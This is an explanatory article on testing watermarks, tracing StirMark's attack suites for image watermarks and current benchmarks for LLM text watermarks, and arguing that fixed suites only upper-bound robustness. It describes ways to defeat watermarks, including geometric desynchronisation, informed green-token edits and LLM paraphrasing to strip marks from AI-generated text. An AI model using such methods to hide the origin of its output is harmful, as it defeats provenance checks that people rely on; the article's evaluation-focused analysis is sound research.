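# Fixed attack suites in watermark testing: StirMark and the benchmarks for language-model watermarks

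## What can a list of attacks show about a watermark?

A digital watermark is a signal that one program adds to an image, recording or text so that another program can recognise the item later. People should not notice the signal. The first methods for digital images date from 1993, as Kutter and Petitcolas recount in *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems*, and copyright protection was among their main uses. Researchers have recently applied the idea to text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hoping to distinguish it from human writing.

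A watermark is of little use unless it survives later changes to the content. Websites compress images, users crop them, and a student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay may reword it. To measure survival, researchers usually run an attack suite, a fixed, published list of modifications, and count how often a program can still find the mark after each one. StirMark, a program released in 1997, made such lists the standard for images. By 2001, watermarks with good StirMark scores were failing attacks that were not on its list. Researchers now test text watermarks with lists too. Whether those scores also overstate security depends partly on what a score on a list can establish.

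### Keys, detectors and thresholds

In watermarking schemes of this kind, one program marks the content with a hidden pattern generated from a secret watermark key, and a second program, the detector, uses the key to check whether the pattern is there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a general form of the detector in *MarkSec*, a framework for comparing attacks on LLM watermarks. The detector computes a score for the item under the key and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is an unmarked item that the detector reports as marked. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but missed watermarks more common, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

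The classic method for images is spread-spectrum marking. The key seeds a random-number generator, which produces a sequence *w* of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel or frequency component. The marking program adds a scaled copy of this sequence to the content *x*, giving y = x + δw, with δ small enough to escape notice. The detector multiplies each value of the content by the corresponding +1 or −1 and averages the products. This average is about zero for unmarked content and about δ for marked content, where every position contributes an extra δ because w times w is always 1. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) gives the statistics for sound, and the same principle applies to images.

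A faint mark becomes detectable when it is spread over many values. If the original values vary around zero with standard deviation σ and there are N of them, their average fluctuates by only about σ/√N. For a mark one tenth as strong as the content (δ = 1, σ = 10) spread over 10,000 values, the fluctuation is 0.1 and the marked average is 1, ten standard deviations from zero. A threshold of 0.4 would give about three false positives per 100,000 unmarked images.

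All this assumes that the detector lines up its sequence with the one in the image. Kutter and Petitcolas point out that removing k samples at regular intervals typically divides the height of the correlation peak by k. Most of the added signal is still in the picture after such an attack, but the detector multiplies the wrong values. This weakness is important in the history of image watermarks because slight warping can completely spoil the alignment while doing little visible damage.

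The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). An LLM writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Before each token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Just before that conversion, the watermark uses the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a constant to the logit of every green token. This makes the model more likely to choose a green token when many words would fit. When only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", its lead is too large for the added constant to matter, so the text carries almost no mark at that point.

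Detection does not require the model. The detector rebuilds the green lists and counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. A writer who has never seen the lists will land on green about γT times by chance, with variance Tγ(1−γ), so the natural score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With a threshold of 4, the theoretical false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated passages of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Chance would give 100 green tokens, and detection required about 128. The marked passages averaged 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

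This is mathematically the same test as the one for images. When γ is one half, counting each green token as +1 and each red token as −1 gives a total of G − (T − G), or 2G − T. Dividing that total by √T gives exactly the z above, so the detector is correlating the text with a keyed pattern of pluses and minuses. The similarity is even clearer in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025), whose detector gives each token a binary label, counts how many labels match a keyed sequence of bits, and applies the same z-test to the count.

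Some text watermarks do not change the logits. Google's SynthID-Text instead uses the key when choosing each token. A keyed random function scores candidate tokens, which are compared in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the next token. According to Li and colleagues, this leaves the model's probabilities largely unchanged. Detection still compares a keyed score with a threshold, as it does for watermarks that change the logits. The detector computes keyed scores for the tokens in the text and checks whether, taken together, they are higher than chance would explain.

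The z-test's false-positive rate can be higher than its formula predicts, as simulations in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found at 200 tokens and γ = 0.5. Repetition in real prose can also raise the rate. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", for example, each repeat of the name adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. An exact binomial test avoids the bell-curve approximation, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test is strictly valid only if the scheme decides each token's colour independently, whereas the original method fixes the size of the green list in advance.

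Researchers commonly avoid these difficulties by running the detector on real unmarked texts and setting the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of them, often 1%. The share of marked texts that the detector then finds is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). A 1% false-positive rate is convenient for research but lax for deployment, because a service that checked a million human-written texts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. At a threshold of 4, it would wrongly flag about 30 if the theoretical rate held.

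### Robustness and security

Robustness is how well a mark stays detectable after the content is modified. Security is resistance to an opponent who uses any available access to try to remove, forge or learn the mark. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, complain that watermarking research had concentrated on robustness and that the two ideas are easy to confuse. A person may compress an image in the same way to save space or to remove the mark, so intent does not neatly separate the two.

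On this account, the difference between them is information. Cayre and colleagues borrow a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that nobody can count on keeping a method secret for years. The analyst should therefore assume that the opponent knows the watermarking algorithm and lacks only the key. Each marked item the opponent sees may leak a little about the key, and the security level is the number of items needed to estimate it. An opponent with detector access can also learn by submitting content and seeing the result. Cayre and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly one query per element of the sequence against a spread-spectrum mark, or about 10,000 queries for the 10,000-value example above.

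No modification on a fixed list learns in this sense. Compression at quality 50 treats the thousandth marked image the same way as the first, whatever the key. A scheme could therefore survive every modification on a long list even if anyone with a few hundred samples could work out its key. Its score would not show that it was secure, because the list does not test for attackers who learn from samples.

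A test also needs to limit how much an attack can change the object, because anyone can remove a watermark by deleting the file. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner build this limit into their definition in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*. They assume a distance between objects, which for pictures reflects how different they look, and require that an adversary who holds a marked object cannot find a similar unmarked one. This quality constraint is easy to state but hard to measure, and they concede that even identifying the right measure of similarity seems difficult for many applications.

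### Why a suite gives only an upper bound

Suppose the quality constraint is settled. Let A stand for all the attacks that respect it and S for the attacks in the suite, and let D(a) be the share of marked items that the detector still finds after attack a. If every attack in S also belongs to A, then

lowest D(a) over S ≥ lowest D(a) over A.

The left-hand side is the lowest robustness figure that a benchmark can report. The right-hand side is the watermark's worst-case robustness, which is what matters when an opponent chooses the attack. The inequality always holds because the minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. The suite's worst result is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness. The two are equal only if the suite includes an attack as strong as any in A, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

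Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. A single attack that removes the mark and leaves the content in good condition shows that the scheme is not robust, while passing the whole suite shows only that these particular modifications, at these strengths, did not work. For some purposes that is enough. Hopper and colleagues observe that certain applications need a mark to withstand only the distortions of physical processes. Similarly, if the only threat to a photograph is a website that resizes and recompresses every upload, a tester can list nearly everything that will happen to the photograph, so S comes close to A.

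Hopper and colleagues also model StirMark in their theory as an attacker limited to a class C of transformations. Security against that attacker is meaningful, but it covers only attacks built from transformations in C. The attacker may also apply one transformation to the output of another, so a benchmark that tries each transformation once, by itself, does not test every attack available even within those limits.

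The gap widens further when an attacker can query the detector. If two attacks each remove the mark from a different half of a set of images, the benchmark will show 50% detection for both. But an attacker with detector access can try each attack separately on every image, keep the version in which the detector finds no mark, and reduce detection to zero.

The inequality depends on S lying inside A. A suite may include attacks that wreck the content, and a low score against one of those doesn't measure a watermark's robustness within the quality constraint. This problem arises with text. When Li and colleagues ranked attacks on a standard web-text dataset by removal alone, SIRA, which rewrites only the most suspicious spans, came first. When they also required the result to pass an automatic check of text quality, simply asking an LLM to paraphrase the passage did better.

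Benchmarks often report an average across attacks, which takes them further from measuring the worst case. For image watermarks, Kutter and Petitcolas proposed giving one point for each successful detection, averaging within each type of attack, and then averaging across types with equal weights to get a score between 0 and 20. Their early results, from August 1998, show how such an average can hide a complete failure on one attack. A commercial product from Digimarc scored between 56% and 100% on eight of the nine rows in their table, including filtering, cropping, rotation and compression, but 0 on the random geometric distortion of StirMark 2.2. Its average over the nine rows is about 76%, or a little over 15 out of 20.

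For an accidental mixture of everyday processing, 76% might be a fair summary, but an attacker can choose to run only StirMark. Kutter and Petitcolas knew this. In the same paper they call tools that do not survive these distortions "unacceptably easy to break", but their averaged score does not reflect that judgment. A scheme that passed the other eight rows perfectly and failed this one completely would score 17.8 out of 20. Adding easy rows to the table would raise the score further without making the watermark any harder to remove.

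### A worked example

The size of the overstatement can be calculated for text watermarks, at least in a simple case. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) simplified the green-list method by using one fixed green list for every position instead of drawing a new list after each token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the green set as the secret key in such a scheme. Changing a token affects only that token's colour, which keeps the arithmetic short.

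With γ = 0.5, a passage of 200 tokens, 150 of them green, has a score of (150 − 100)/√50, or 7.07, well above a threshold of 4. The score falls below the threshold only if the passage has 128 or fewer green tokens.

If a benchmark tests the scheme by replacing tokens at random, each change lowers the expected green count by only a quarter of a token, because the original token is green with probability 0.75 and its replacement with probability 0.5. Many of the changes replace tokens that were already red, or swap one green token for another. It takes about 87 changes to bring the expected score below 4, and roughly half of the attacked passages would still set off the detector.

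An attacker who knows the green list can turn a green token red with every change, so 22 changes always reduce the green count from 150 to 128. The random-edit test therefore overstates worst-case robustness about fourfold, measured by the number of tokens an attacker must change.

Suppose the quality constraint allows at most 50 changed tokens. Random editing within that limit leaves about 137 green tokens on average, and the detector would still catch about 98% of passages like this one. It would catch none after informed editing within the same limit. A benchmark that contained only random edits would report the 98%, which is accurate for random edits but doesn't measure detection after informed ones.

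The ratio depends on how strongly the text carries the mark. Each random change removes, on average, the passage's green share minus γ, so the test is most misleading for weak marks:

| Green tokens at the start (of 200) | Informed changes needed | Random changes needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72 | 144 | 2.0 |
| 160 | 32 | 106 | 3.3 |
| 150 | 22 | 87 | 4.0 |
| 140 | 12 | 59 | 4.9 |

The threshold hardly affects the ratio of random to informed changes. At a threshold of 2.33, which in theory gives a 1% false-positive rate, the passage with 150 green tokens needs 34 informed changes or about 135 random ones.

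Kirchenbauer and colleagues made a similar comparison for a strict version of their own scheme, which never uses red tokens. Because each token determines the next token's list, one well-chosen change can make two tokens red. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, 200 fully informed changes produce up to 400 red tokens and a score of about 6.3, which is still detectable. The same number of blind changes produces about 200 red tokens and a score near 19.

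The figure of 22 is for an attacker who has the key, which is meant to be secret. It is therefore a minimum, and an attacker who knows less will need more changes. Some of the 22 may also be hard to make without damaging the prose, if no red word fits. Still, a fixed green list is hard to keep secret, because the watermark favours the same words in every text the model produces. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who observes enough output may learn to guess the list. They judge a useful attack surprisingly difficult in practice for someone without access to the original model, and suggest refreshing the list from time to time. Experiments with adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the particular watermark under test, could show how near real attackers come to the minimum.

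Even a guaranteed minimum of robustness applies to only one kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues define security against every adversary who stays within a set number of insertions, deletions and replacements, which covers far more attacks than any list could. They acknowledge that a paraphrase by another LLM can change enough tokens to exceed that number while keeping the meaning, and a reader may hardly notice the difference.

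### Coverage gaps and overfitting

In the worked example, nobody tuned the watermark to do well against random edits. The score was too high only because the test left out the informed attack. This is a coverage gap, an overstatement that arises because the suite lacks strong attacks. It affects every scheme tested with the suite, including schemes whose designers had never heard of it.

Overfitting to the suite happens when designers choose or adjust a watermark by its score on the list, and the score rises by more than the robustness does. The rotation test in Kutter and Petitcolas's early table used angles of 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees in each direction. A designer who had read the list could make the detector undo each of those six rotations before computing its correlation. The watermark would then do very well on the rotation test but might fail on an image rotated by 1.5 degrees. Overfitting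 can happen without anyone cheating. If twenty research groups try twenty variants and publish the ones with the best scores, the published designs will tend to resist the listed attacks better than the ones they meet in use.

Both faults also appeared in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the commonly used attacks as a manageable substitute for the true worst case, and warn that models may end up optimised for the substitute. When they used a different family of search methods as attacks, the accuracy of several recently proposed defences fell to near zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that testing with attacks that pursue a substitute objective tends to overestimate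 robustness, and that training a model to resist those attacks does not guarantee that it will resist others.

When a watermark scores well on a suite but fails under a new attack, the cause could be a coverage gap in the suite or overfitting to it, and telling them apart takes a comparison. Suppose an old watermark, designed before the suite existed, scores 80% on the suite and 50% on a held-out test, which uses attacks that the watermark's designers did not use during development. A newer watermark, tuned on the suite, scores 95% and 50%. The 30 points that both lose point to a coverage gap, because the old watermark could not have been tuned on the suite. The further 15 points that the newer one loses are a sign of overfitting. Held-out attacks work best for this comparison when they resemble the published ones in kind and strength, like the rotation by a degree and a half, because a much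 stronger attack would defeat both watermarks and obscure the difference between them.

A benchmark's maintainers can narrow a coverage gap by adding stronger attacks to the list. This helps against overfitting only until designers tune their watermarks to the longer list, so the maintainers would have to withhold some attacks or keep changing them.

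## How did StirMark change the testing of image watermarks?

Before StirMark, researchers usually tested their image watermarks with their own pictures, attacks and procedures, as Petitcolas and Anderson complained in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (1999). To find out which of two marks was stronger, a reader had to program both from the published descriptions and test them side by side, and the reader's versions would probably be weaker than the originals. Most papers covered JPEG compression, random noise, blurring, resizing and cropping, but few covered rotation. Some authors said only that their mark withstood common processing "when used on some standard images".

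Even papers that used the same attack could apply it at different strengths. Kutter and Petitcolas note that many authors claimed resistance to noise without saying how much they had added. Several papers plotted errors against the strength of the attack but left out how visible the mark was. These plots are nearly useless for comparison, because a designer can make almost any mark harder to remove by embedding it more strongly, which makes the picture worse.

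The music industry's trade body, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), had already asked in June 1997 for an audio mark that would survive a list of operations, including two conversions to analogue and back, a 10% change of speed and MPEG compression. It also required that there be no other way to remove the mark without making the recording unusable. A tester can quickly check the listed operations, but no finite set of tests can confirm the second requirement, because it covers every attack that leaves the recording usable.

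### Breaking the alignment

StirMark grew out of an attack on marked audio. *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998) describes cutting a marked recording into chunks of 500 samples and deleting or duplicating one sample at random in each. After filtering, the change was almost inaudible, even in classical music, but it moved the marked samples away from the positions the detector checked. The researchers, all at the University of Cambridge, then tried the same thing on a picture marked with a program called SysCoP. They deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others, keeping the picture's width the same. SysCoP's own reader found a valid mark before the attack and none afterwards.

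Such small deletions do so much damage because each one shifts all later samples one place earlier, which splits the content into segments with different offsets. The detector can slide its sequence of +1s and −1s along to look for a match, but each position lines up with only one segment. In the other segments, it multiplies by the wrong signs and the products cancel. With k deletions at regular intervals there are about k segments, so the correlation peak falls to about 1/k of its original height.

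In the earlier example of a faint mark spread over 10,000 values, the detector's average was 1, its random fluctuation 0.1 and its threshold 0.4. Deleting ten values lowers the expected peak to about 0.1, no larger than the fluctuation, although 99.9% of the values remain. Noise is far less effective. Random noise as strong as the picture itself would ruin the picture but raise the fluctuation only to about 0.14, leaving the marked average seven standard deviations above zero. A designer who tested only with noise would have concluded that the mark was nearly indestructible.

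Markus Kuhn, then a PhD student, released StirMark 1.0 in November 1997. The program imitates what happens to a picture when someone prints it on a good printer and scans it again. It begins by moving the four corners of the image, A, B, C and D, by small random amounts. Every other point keeps its relative position between them, given by two fixed numbers α and β between 0 and 1:

M = α[βA + (1 − β)D] + (1 − α)[βB + (1 − β)C]

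By default, a corner can move inward by up to 2% of the picture's shorter side, or about 10 pixels in a picture 512 pixels square. If one corner moves by 8 pixels and the others stay fixed, the centre moves by 2 pixels and points near the opposite corner hardly move. The displacement varies across the picture, so a detector that tries one overall shift after another will never find one that fits the whole picture.

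The new pixel positions usually fall between the old ones, so StirMark has to resample. For each new pixel, it finds the corresponding point in the old picture and estimates the colour there from the surrounding pixels. Petitcolas and colleagues first used linear interpolation, but it blurred the picture enough to make the removal of the mark open to dispute, so they switched to a filter that in theory reconstructs a photograph perfectly. StirMark also changes the colour values by a small, smoothly varying amount, by default at most 1.5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, to imitate a scanner's imperfections.

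Version 2 added two more displacements. One bends the whole picture, moving the centre most and the borders hardly at all. The other is a fine ripple of the form λ sin(ω<sub>x</sub>x) sin(ω<sub>y</sub>y) + n(x, y), where n is random. Moderate JPEG compression usually follows, because it makes the attack more effective.

People rarely notice these distortions because they don't remember the exact position of each pixel, and a face that has moved three pixels to the left looks the same to them. The damage becomes obvious only after several passes through the program. In *StirMark 3.1*, the notes supplied with a later version, Petitcolas and Kuhn stress that the distortions only prevent the detector from finding the mark and do not remove it. A detector that could estimate and reverse the distortion might therefore read the mark again, and Petitcolas and colleagues suggested that progress might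 come from better ways to recognise marks after distortion.

### The first results

One of the best-known academic schemes of the time, from the electronics company NEC, hid its mark in the 1,000 largest frequency components of an image. Its designers reasoned that an attacker could not alter these without spoiling the picture. Petitcolas and colleagues marked a photograph of King's College Chapel with the designers' recommended settings. One pass through StirMark reduced the similarity between the original and extracted marks from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the level needed for detection.

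Commercial products did no better at first. Kuhn (1997) reported on the web page for version 1.0, *StirMark*, that the program could "more or less reliably" make the marks unrecognisable for every tool the group had found, especially when JPEG compression followed. Kuhn hoped to make surviving StirMark a minimum requirement. Petitcolas and colleagues wrote that this standard already ruled out most commercial schemes.

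Petitcolas and Anderson published the first scored comparison of watermarking products in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems* (1998). They marked five images with each of six products, applied 42 transformations to each marked image, and gave each product up to 20 points per type of test. The table shows seven of the ten types of test and the average over all ten.

| Test | Digimarc | SureSign | EikonaMark | JK_PGS | Giovanni | SysCoP |
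|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| JPEG compression | 11.2 | 14.4 | 18 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Scaling | 14 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Cropping | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Rotation with cropping | 16 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| StirMark 1.0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StirMark 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 15.4 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

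EikonaMark scored highest on JPEG compression, so a buyer who had read only compression results would have ranked it first, but it scored zero on every geometric test. SysCoP likewise scored respectably on filtering and compression but zero on scaling, cropping, rotation and flipping. This is roughly what one would expect of products from a field that had mostly tested compression and noise.

The scores of 16 for Digimarc and SureSign on StirMark 1.0 are hard to reconcile with Kuhn's statement that the same program could defeat every tool. Compression may explain the difference, since Kuhn said the attack worked best when followed by JPEG compression. The ten types of test account for all 42 transformations, so each image went through StirMark 2.2 only once, and each product's score of zero is based on only five trials. A mark with a 20% chance of surviving each trial would fail all five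 about a third of the time. Kuhn had advised testers to repeat the random distortion with different seeds, such as 1 to 100, to measure how often a mark survived.

A second round of tests, which Petitcolas and Anderson published in June 1999, supports the general finding. They used six images and newer software, and adjusted most of the marks to a common visual quality. Digimarc's mark survived the random distortion in one image in six (17%), and the marks from SureSign and the University of Geneva never did. All three survived blurring every time. They report that the averages had settled after four images, which is reassuring about the other tests but less so about the random distortion, which almost no mark survived.

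The Cambridge researchers had found these attacks by studying particular schemes. Echo hiding, which stores information in very short echoes added to a recording, withstood the jitter that defeated other audio marks. The researchers defeated it with a program that estimated the delay and strength of each echo, subtracted it, and repeated this until it could find no more. To evade a commercial service that searched the web for marked pictures, they cut a picture into small tiles and placed them side by side on a web page. The browser displayed the same pixels, but each tile was too small for the detector to read. Petitcolas and colleagues described their general method as choosing a scheme and then inventing a distortion to defeat it, and they left open whether any scheme could resist an opponent who worked that way.

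StirMark made one attack produced by that method available to everybody. It was not aimed at a particular algorithm, and its success against so many watermarking products showed how widespread the alignment problem was. But someone who ran StirMark on a new watermark in 1999 was repeating an attack that its inventors had devised for the watermarks of 1997.

### Making the comparison fair

Martin Kutter, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, worked with Petitcolas on the rest of the procedure. *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems* (Kutter and Petitcolas, 1999) starts from the trade-offs in any design. A mark is easier to destroy if it carries more information, and making it harder to destroy also makes it easier to see. To compare the robustness of two schemes, a tester therefore has to hold the amount of information and the visibility of the mark fixed.

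They settled on about 70 bits of information. A code the size of an ISBN or a sound-recording identifier would take up most of that, and the rest would hold the year of copyright, the permissions granted and a content rating. The benchmark used 80 bits for most types of scheme. Commercial software did not always let testers choose the number of bits, so the early comparisons were less strict than the method required.

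Visual quality was harder to fix. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value, 255, with the average squared difference E between two images:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / E)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller difference between the marked image and the original. Petitcolas and Anderson used the strongest mark that kept the PSNR above 38 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 levels per pixel. Kutter and Petitcolas preferred a measure based on human vision, because noise is much less visible in foliage than in clear sky. They converted its result to a five-point scale and required a rating of at least 4, which means "perceptible, not annoying".

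These limits applied to the picture after marking and before the attack. Nothing in the procedure measured how much the attack damaged the picture. PSNR could not have done so, because a picture shifted by one pixel looks the same but differs from the original almost everywhere. Testers had to judge by eye whether an attacked picture was still worth stealing, and some attacks on the list left pictures that were not. One was JPEG compression at a quality of 10, although Petitcolas and Kuhn concede that most pictures look very poor at that setting. They kept it because some marks survived it and it helped to separate the better schemes.

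Kutter and Petitcolas also asked testers to repeat every test with several keys and on many kinds of image, then average the results. A mark that holds up well in a scanned photograph may do badly in a computer-generated picture. Some of the standard test images had been scanned from copyrighted material, and Kutter and Petitcolas thought it somewhat hypocritical to use them for research on copyright protection. They assembled a new set of images from photographers who had given permission.

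With these quantities under control, a tester can plot the share of wrongly read bits against the strength of an attack. Kutter and Petitcolas demonstrated this with two spread-spectrum marks of 100 bits, one added directly to the pixels and the other to a wavelet transform, which separates coarse features from fine detail. They set both to a visual quality of 4.5, compressed the picture at a range of JPEG settings and repeated each test with ten random keys. The wavelet version made fewer errors across the whole range, which a test at a single setting could not have shown. They also recommended plotting true detections against false ones as the threshold varies, since a comparison at one threshold can favour the wrong scheme.

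The demonstration applied one kind of attack to one picture, the widely used Lena portrait. It illustrates the graphs well, but by the paper's own standards it is little evidence that wavelet marks are better in general.

Kutter and Petitcolas's list of attacks was much longer, and they called it a minimum. It contained compression, flipping, rotation, cropping, scaling, the deletion of lines, StirMark's random distortion, and combinations of geometric changes with JPEG. It also included filters, sharpening, changes of contrast and colour, added noise, and printing and scanning. Three other attacks require more than a single marked image. An attacker can average several copies that carry different marks, use the marking software to add a second mark, or make small changes while checking the detector's output.

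### How the list became a score

StirMark did not contain everything in that minimum. Its first version applied only the random distortion. Version 2.2 could run a standard series of tests on a picture with one command, and version 3.0 added shearing, sharpening and the removal of rows and columns. By version 3.1, in April 1999, the series included rotations of 0.25 to 90 degrees, twelve levels of JPEG compression, nine levels of cropping and three slight linear distortions with published coefficients. A developer could also run a single category, such as rotation, by itself.

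StirMark still lacked added noise and changes of brightness or contrast, which Petitcolas and Anderson planned to include in later versions. Adding more transformations would not cover attacks that average several copies, add a second mark or consult the detector. StirMark read one picture and wrote out modified copies, which the tester then gave to the detector, so it could not choose its next change based on the detector's last answer.

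The scoring followed the scheme described earlier, averaging first within each type of attack and then across types. For most tools, success meant that the detector recovered every hidden bit. For example, Digimarc was tested for compression at ten JPEG settings on each of five images. Its mark survived in 28 of the 50 cases, or 56%, which gave it a score of 11.2 out of 20. Its zero on StirMark 2.2 came from five cases but counted as much as the compression score in the final average.

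Averaging by type kept the many JPEG and cropping tests from dominating the score. Without it, the random distortion would have made up 1/42 of the score instead of 1/10. But Kutter and Petitcolas gave horizontal flipping the same weight as the distortion that defeated every product, and they acknowledged that their first version did not weight attacks by importance. The journal version of their paper added that the choice and strength of attacks should depend heavily on the watermark's purpose, but StirMark still applied one fixed set of attacks to every watermark.

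### A public testing service

The next version of StirMark was meant to correct this. In September 2000, Petitcolas proposed an independent service in *Watermarking schemes evaluation* that would test watermarks automatically and could publish the results. By then he had moved to Microsoft Research and taken over the development of StirMark from Kuhn. Buyers could trust a vendor's claims or run their own tests, but he argued that only a third party with public methods could evaluate watermarks objectively.

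Companies did not like to hand over their software, but Petitcolas concluded that a tester must have at least the detection software. He considered a test without it, in which the tester sends the company an image and gets back a marked copy. The tester then secretly picks one of the two, distorts it, and asks the company whether the mark is present. A company that was only guessing would have about one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row. But because the company has both the original and the marked copy, it can compare the distorted image with them, work out what the tester did, reverse the distortion and then look for the mark. Its answers would be correct even if its detector could not read the distorted image.

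The service therefore asked developers for a compiled program library, which let them keep their source code private. *Évaluation automatique des méthodes de tatouage* (Raynal, Petitcolas and Fontaine, 2001) describes the design of StirMark Benchmark 4, the rewritten program behind the service. The library had to provide three functions, to describe the scheme, embed a mark and extract it. The benchmark's own code was open so that anyone could reproduce a result or add a new attack.

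An evaluation profile specified which tests the program would run, at what strengths and on what material. A profile for radio broadcast watermarks might apply a low-pass filter to voices and songs, while one for medical picture watermarks would apply noise and mild compression to medical images. Profiles addressed the complaint that one fixed list of tests could not suit every purpose. They also brought the benchmark closer to the case in which nobody is trying to remove the mark and a tester can list nearly everything that will happen to the content.

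In place of a mark out of 20, each scheme would receive an assurance level for each property, and it had to pass every test at a level to earn it. Good results on easy tests could therefore no longer make up for a failure. Raynal and colleagues defined the levels of robustness by the effort an attacker would need. The low level would stop honest users from damaging the mark by accident, the high level would require an attacker with special tools and good knowledge of the field, and the extreme level would require a team of specialists. Their sample requirements include these:

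| Test | Zero | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality down to | 90 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Cropping down to | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Rotation up to | none | 2° | 5°, also 90° | 7°, also 180° |
| Contrast change up to | none | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The requirements do not match the definitions. The definitions describe attackers with special tools and good knowledge of watermarking, but the higher levels only test larger amounts of ordinary editing, such as a rotation of 7 degrees instead of 5. A scheme could pass them all without facing an attack that took skill to devise. The sample also leaves out StirMark's random distortion, the one attack that had defeated every product in 1998. Raynal and colleagues offered the sample only as an example and gave no figures for the extreme level. Petitcolas had written that automatic tests could assess only the first levels.

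Some of the new tests did more than edit the marked image. A watermark needs so many possible keys that an attacker cannot try them all. Petitcolas, Steinebach and colleagues asked for at least 2⁶⁴ in *A public automated web-based evaluation service for watermarking schemes*. But a large number of keys gives less protection if different keys produce similar marks. The researchers planned to mark an item with one key and then try to detect the mark with others, some differing in only a few bits and some chosen at random. If a wrong key worked, an attacker would have fewer possibilities to search than the key's length would imply. This tests security in the sense used earlier, but it does not show whether an attacker could learn the key from marked samples.

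They also proposed tests in which several customers combine copies that carry different marks, for example by averaging them. These tests filled one of the gaps in StirMark 3.1.

The program would also test for false alarms, by looking for marks in unmarked material and for a wrong message in marked material. Petitcolas pointed out that some applications tolerate only one false alarm in 10⁸ or even 10¹². Such rates are too low to confirm by simple counting. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10⁸, a tester would have to run the detector on about 300 million unmarked items without a false alarm. A mathematical model can give an estimate from less data, but the tester then needs to know how the algorithm works, which companies treated as a trade secret.

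The service also extended the method to sound, where its designers sorted attacks into families such as changes of loudness, filters and added noise. They report that a mark that survived one attack in a family often survived the others too, but they give no figures for how often. If the pattern holds widely, a few tests from each family can replace many, and a mark strengthened against a listed attack should gain some protection against unlisted attacks in the same family. It would not help against a family that nobody has thought of.

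Raynal and colleagues wrote in 2001 that implementation of the service had only just begun. The program still measured visual quality by PSNR, which they considered unsuitable, and they had not yet developed a way to present the results. They also worried that someone might submit malicious code, or a deliberately weakened copy of a rival's watermark to damage its reputation, though they expected few enough submissions to check by hand. Two related projects were under way that year: Certimark, a European consortium, and Checkmark, a second-generation benchmark from Geneva.

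### What a common test gained

Standard tests made some claims much easier to check. A researcher could run the same transformations on the same pictures and compare the two tables of results, without rebuilding a rival's method. The tests treated each scheme as a black box, so they worked equally well on commercial products whose makers would not explain them. Anyone with a marked picture and a copy of the free program could also find out in minutes whether a slight distortion defeated the detector, and a company could no longer answer that the attack existed only in a laboratory.

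Detailed results could also show designers which weaknesses to fix. The University of Geneva's mark survived only 13% of the tests that sheared the picture in one direction and 4% in the other. By the time Petitcolas and Anderson published those figures, the Geneva group had already extended its method to deal with shearing. Before StirMark, a group whose mark could not survive shearing might not have tested for shearing at all.

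Even with StirMark available, researchers did not all test watermarks in the same way. *OR-Benchmark* (2015), which introduced another open benchmark for digital watermarks, said that most researchers still compared their algorithms with rival ones on selected points, and it called for a general and fair test.

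## Were image watermarks built to pass StirMark, and what did their scores hide?

After StirMark's release, designers looked for ways to detect a watermark in a picture that had been rotated, resized or sheared. The simplest is to undo every possible distortion in turn and run the detector after each attempt. Dugelay, Roche and colleagues point out in *Still Image Watermarking Robust to Local Geometric Distortions* that this soon becomes unmanageable as the number of possible distortions grows, and produces many more false positives. If each attempt has a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a detector that makes 10,000 independent attempts per picture will report a mark in about a quarter of unmarked pictures.

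### Finding the pattern again

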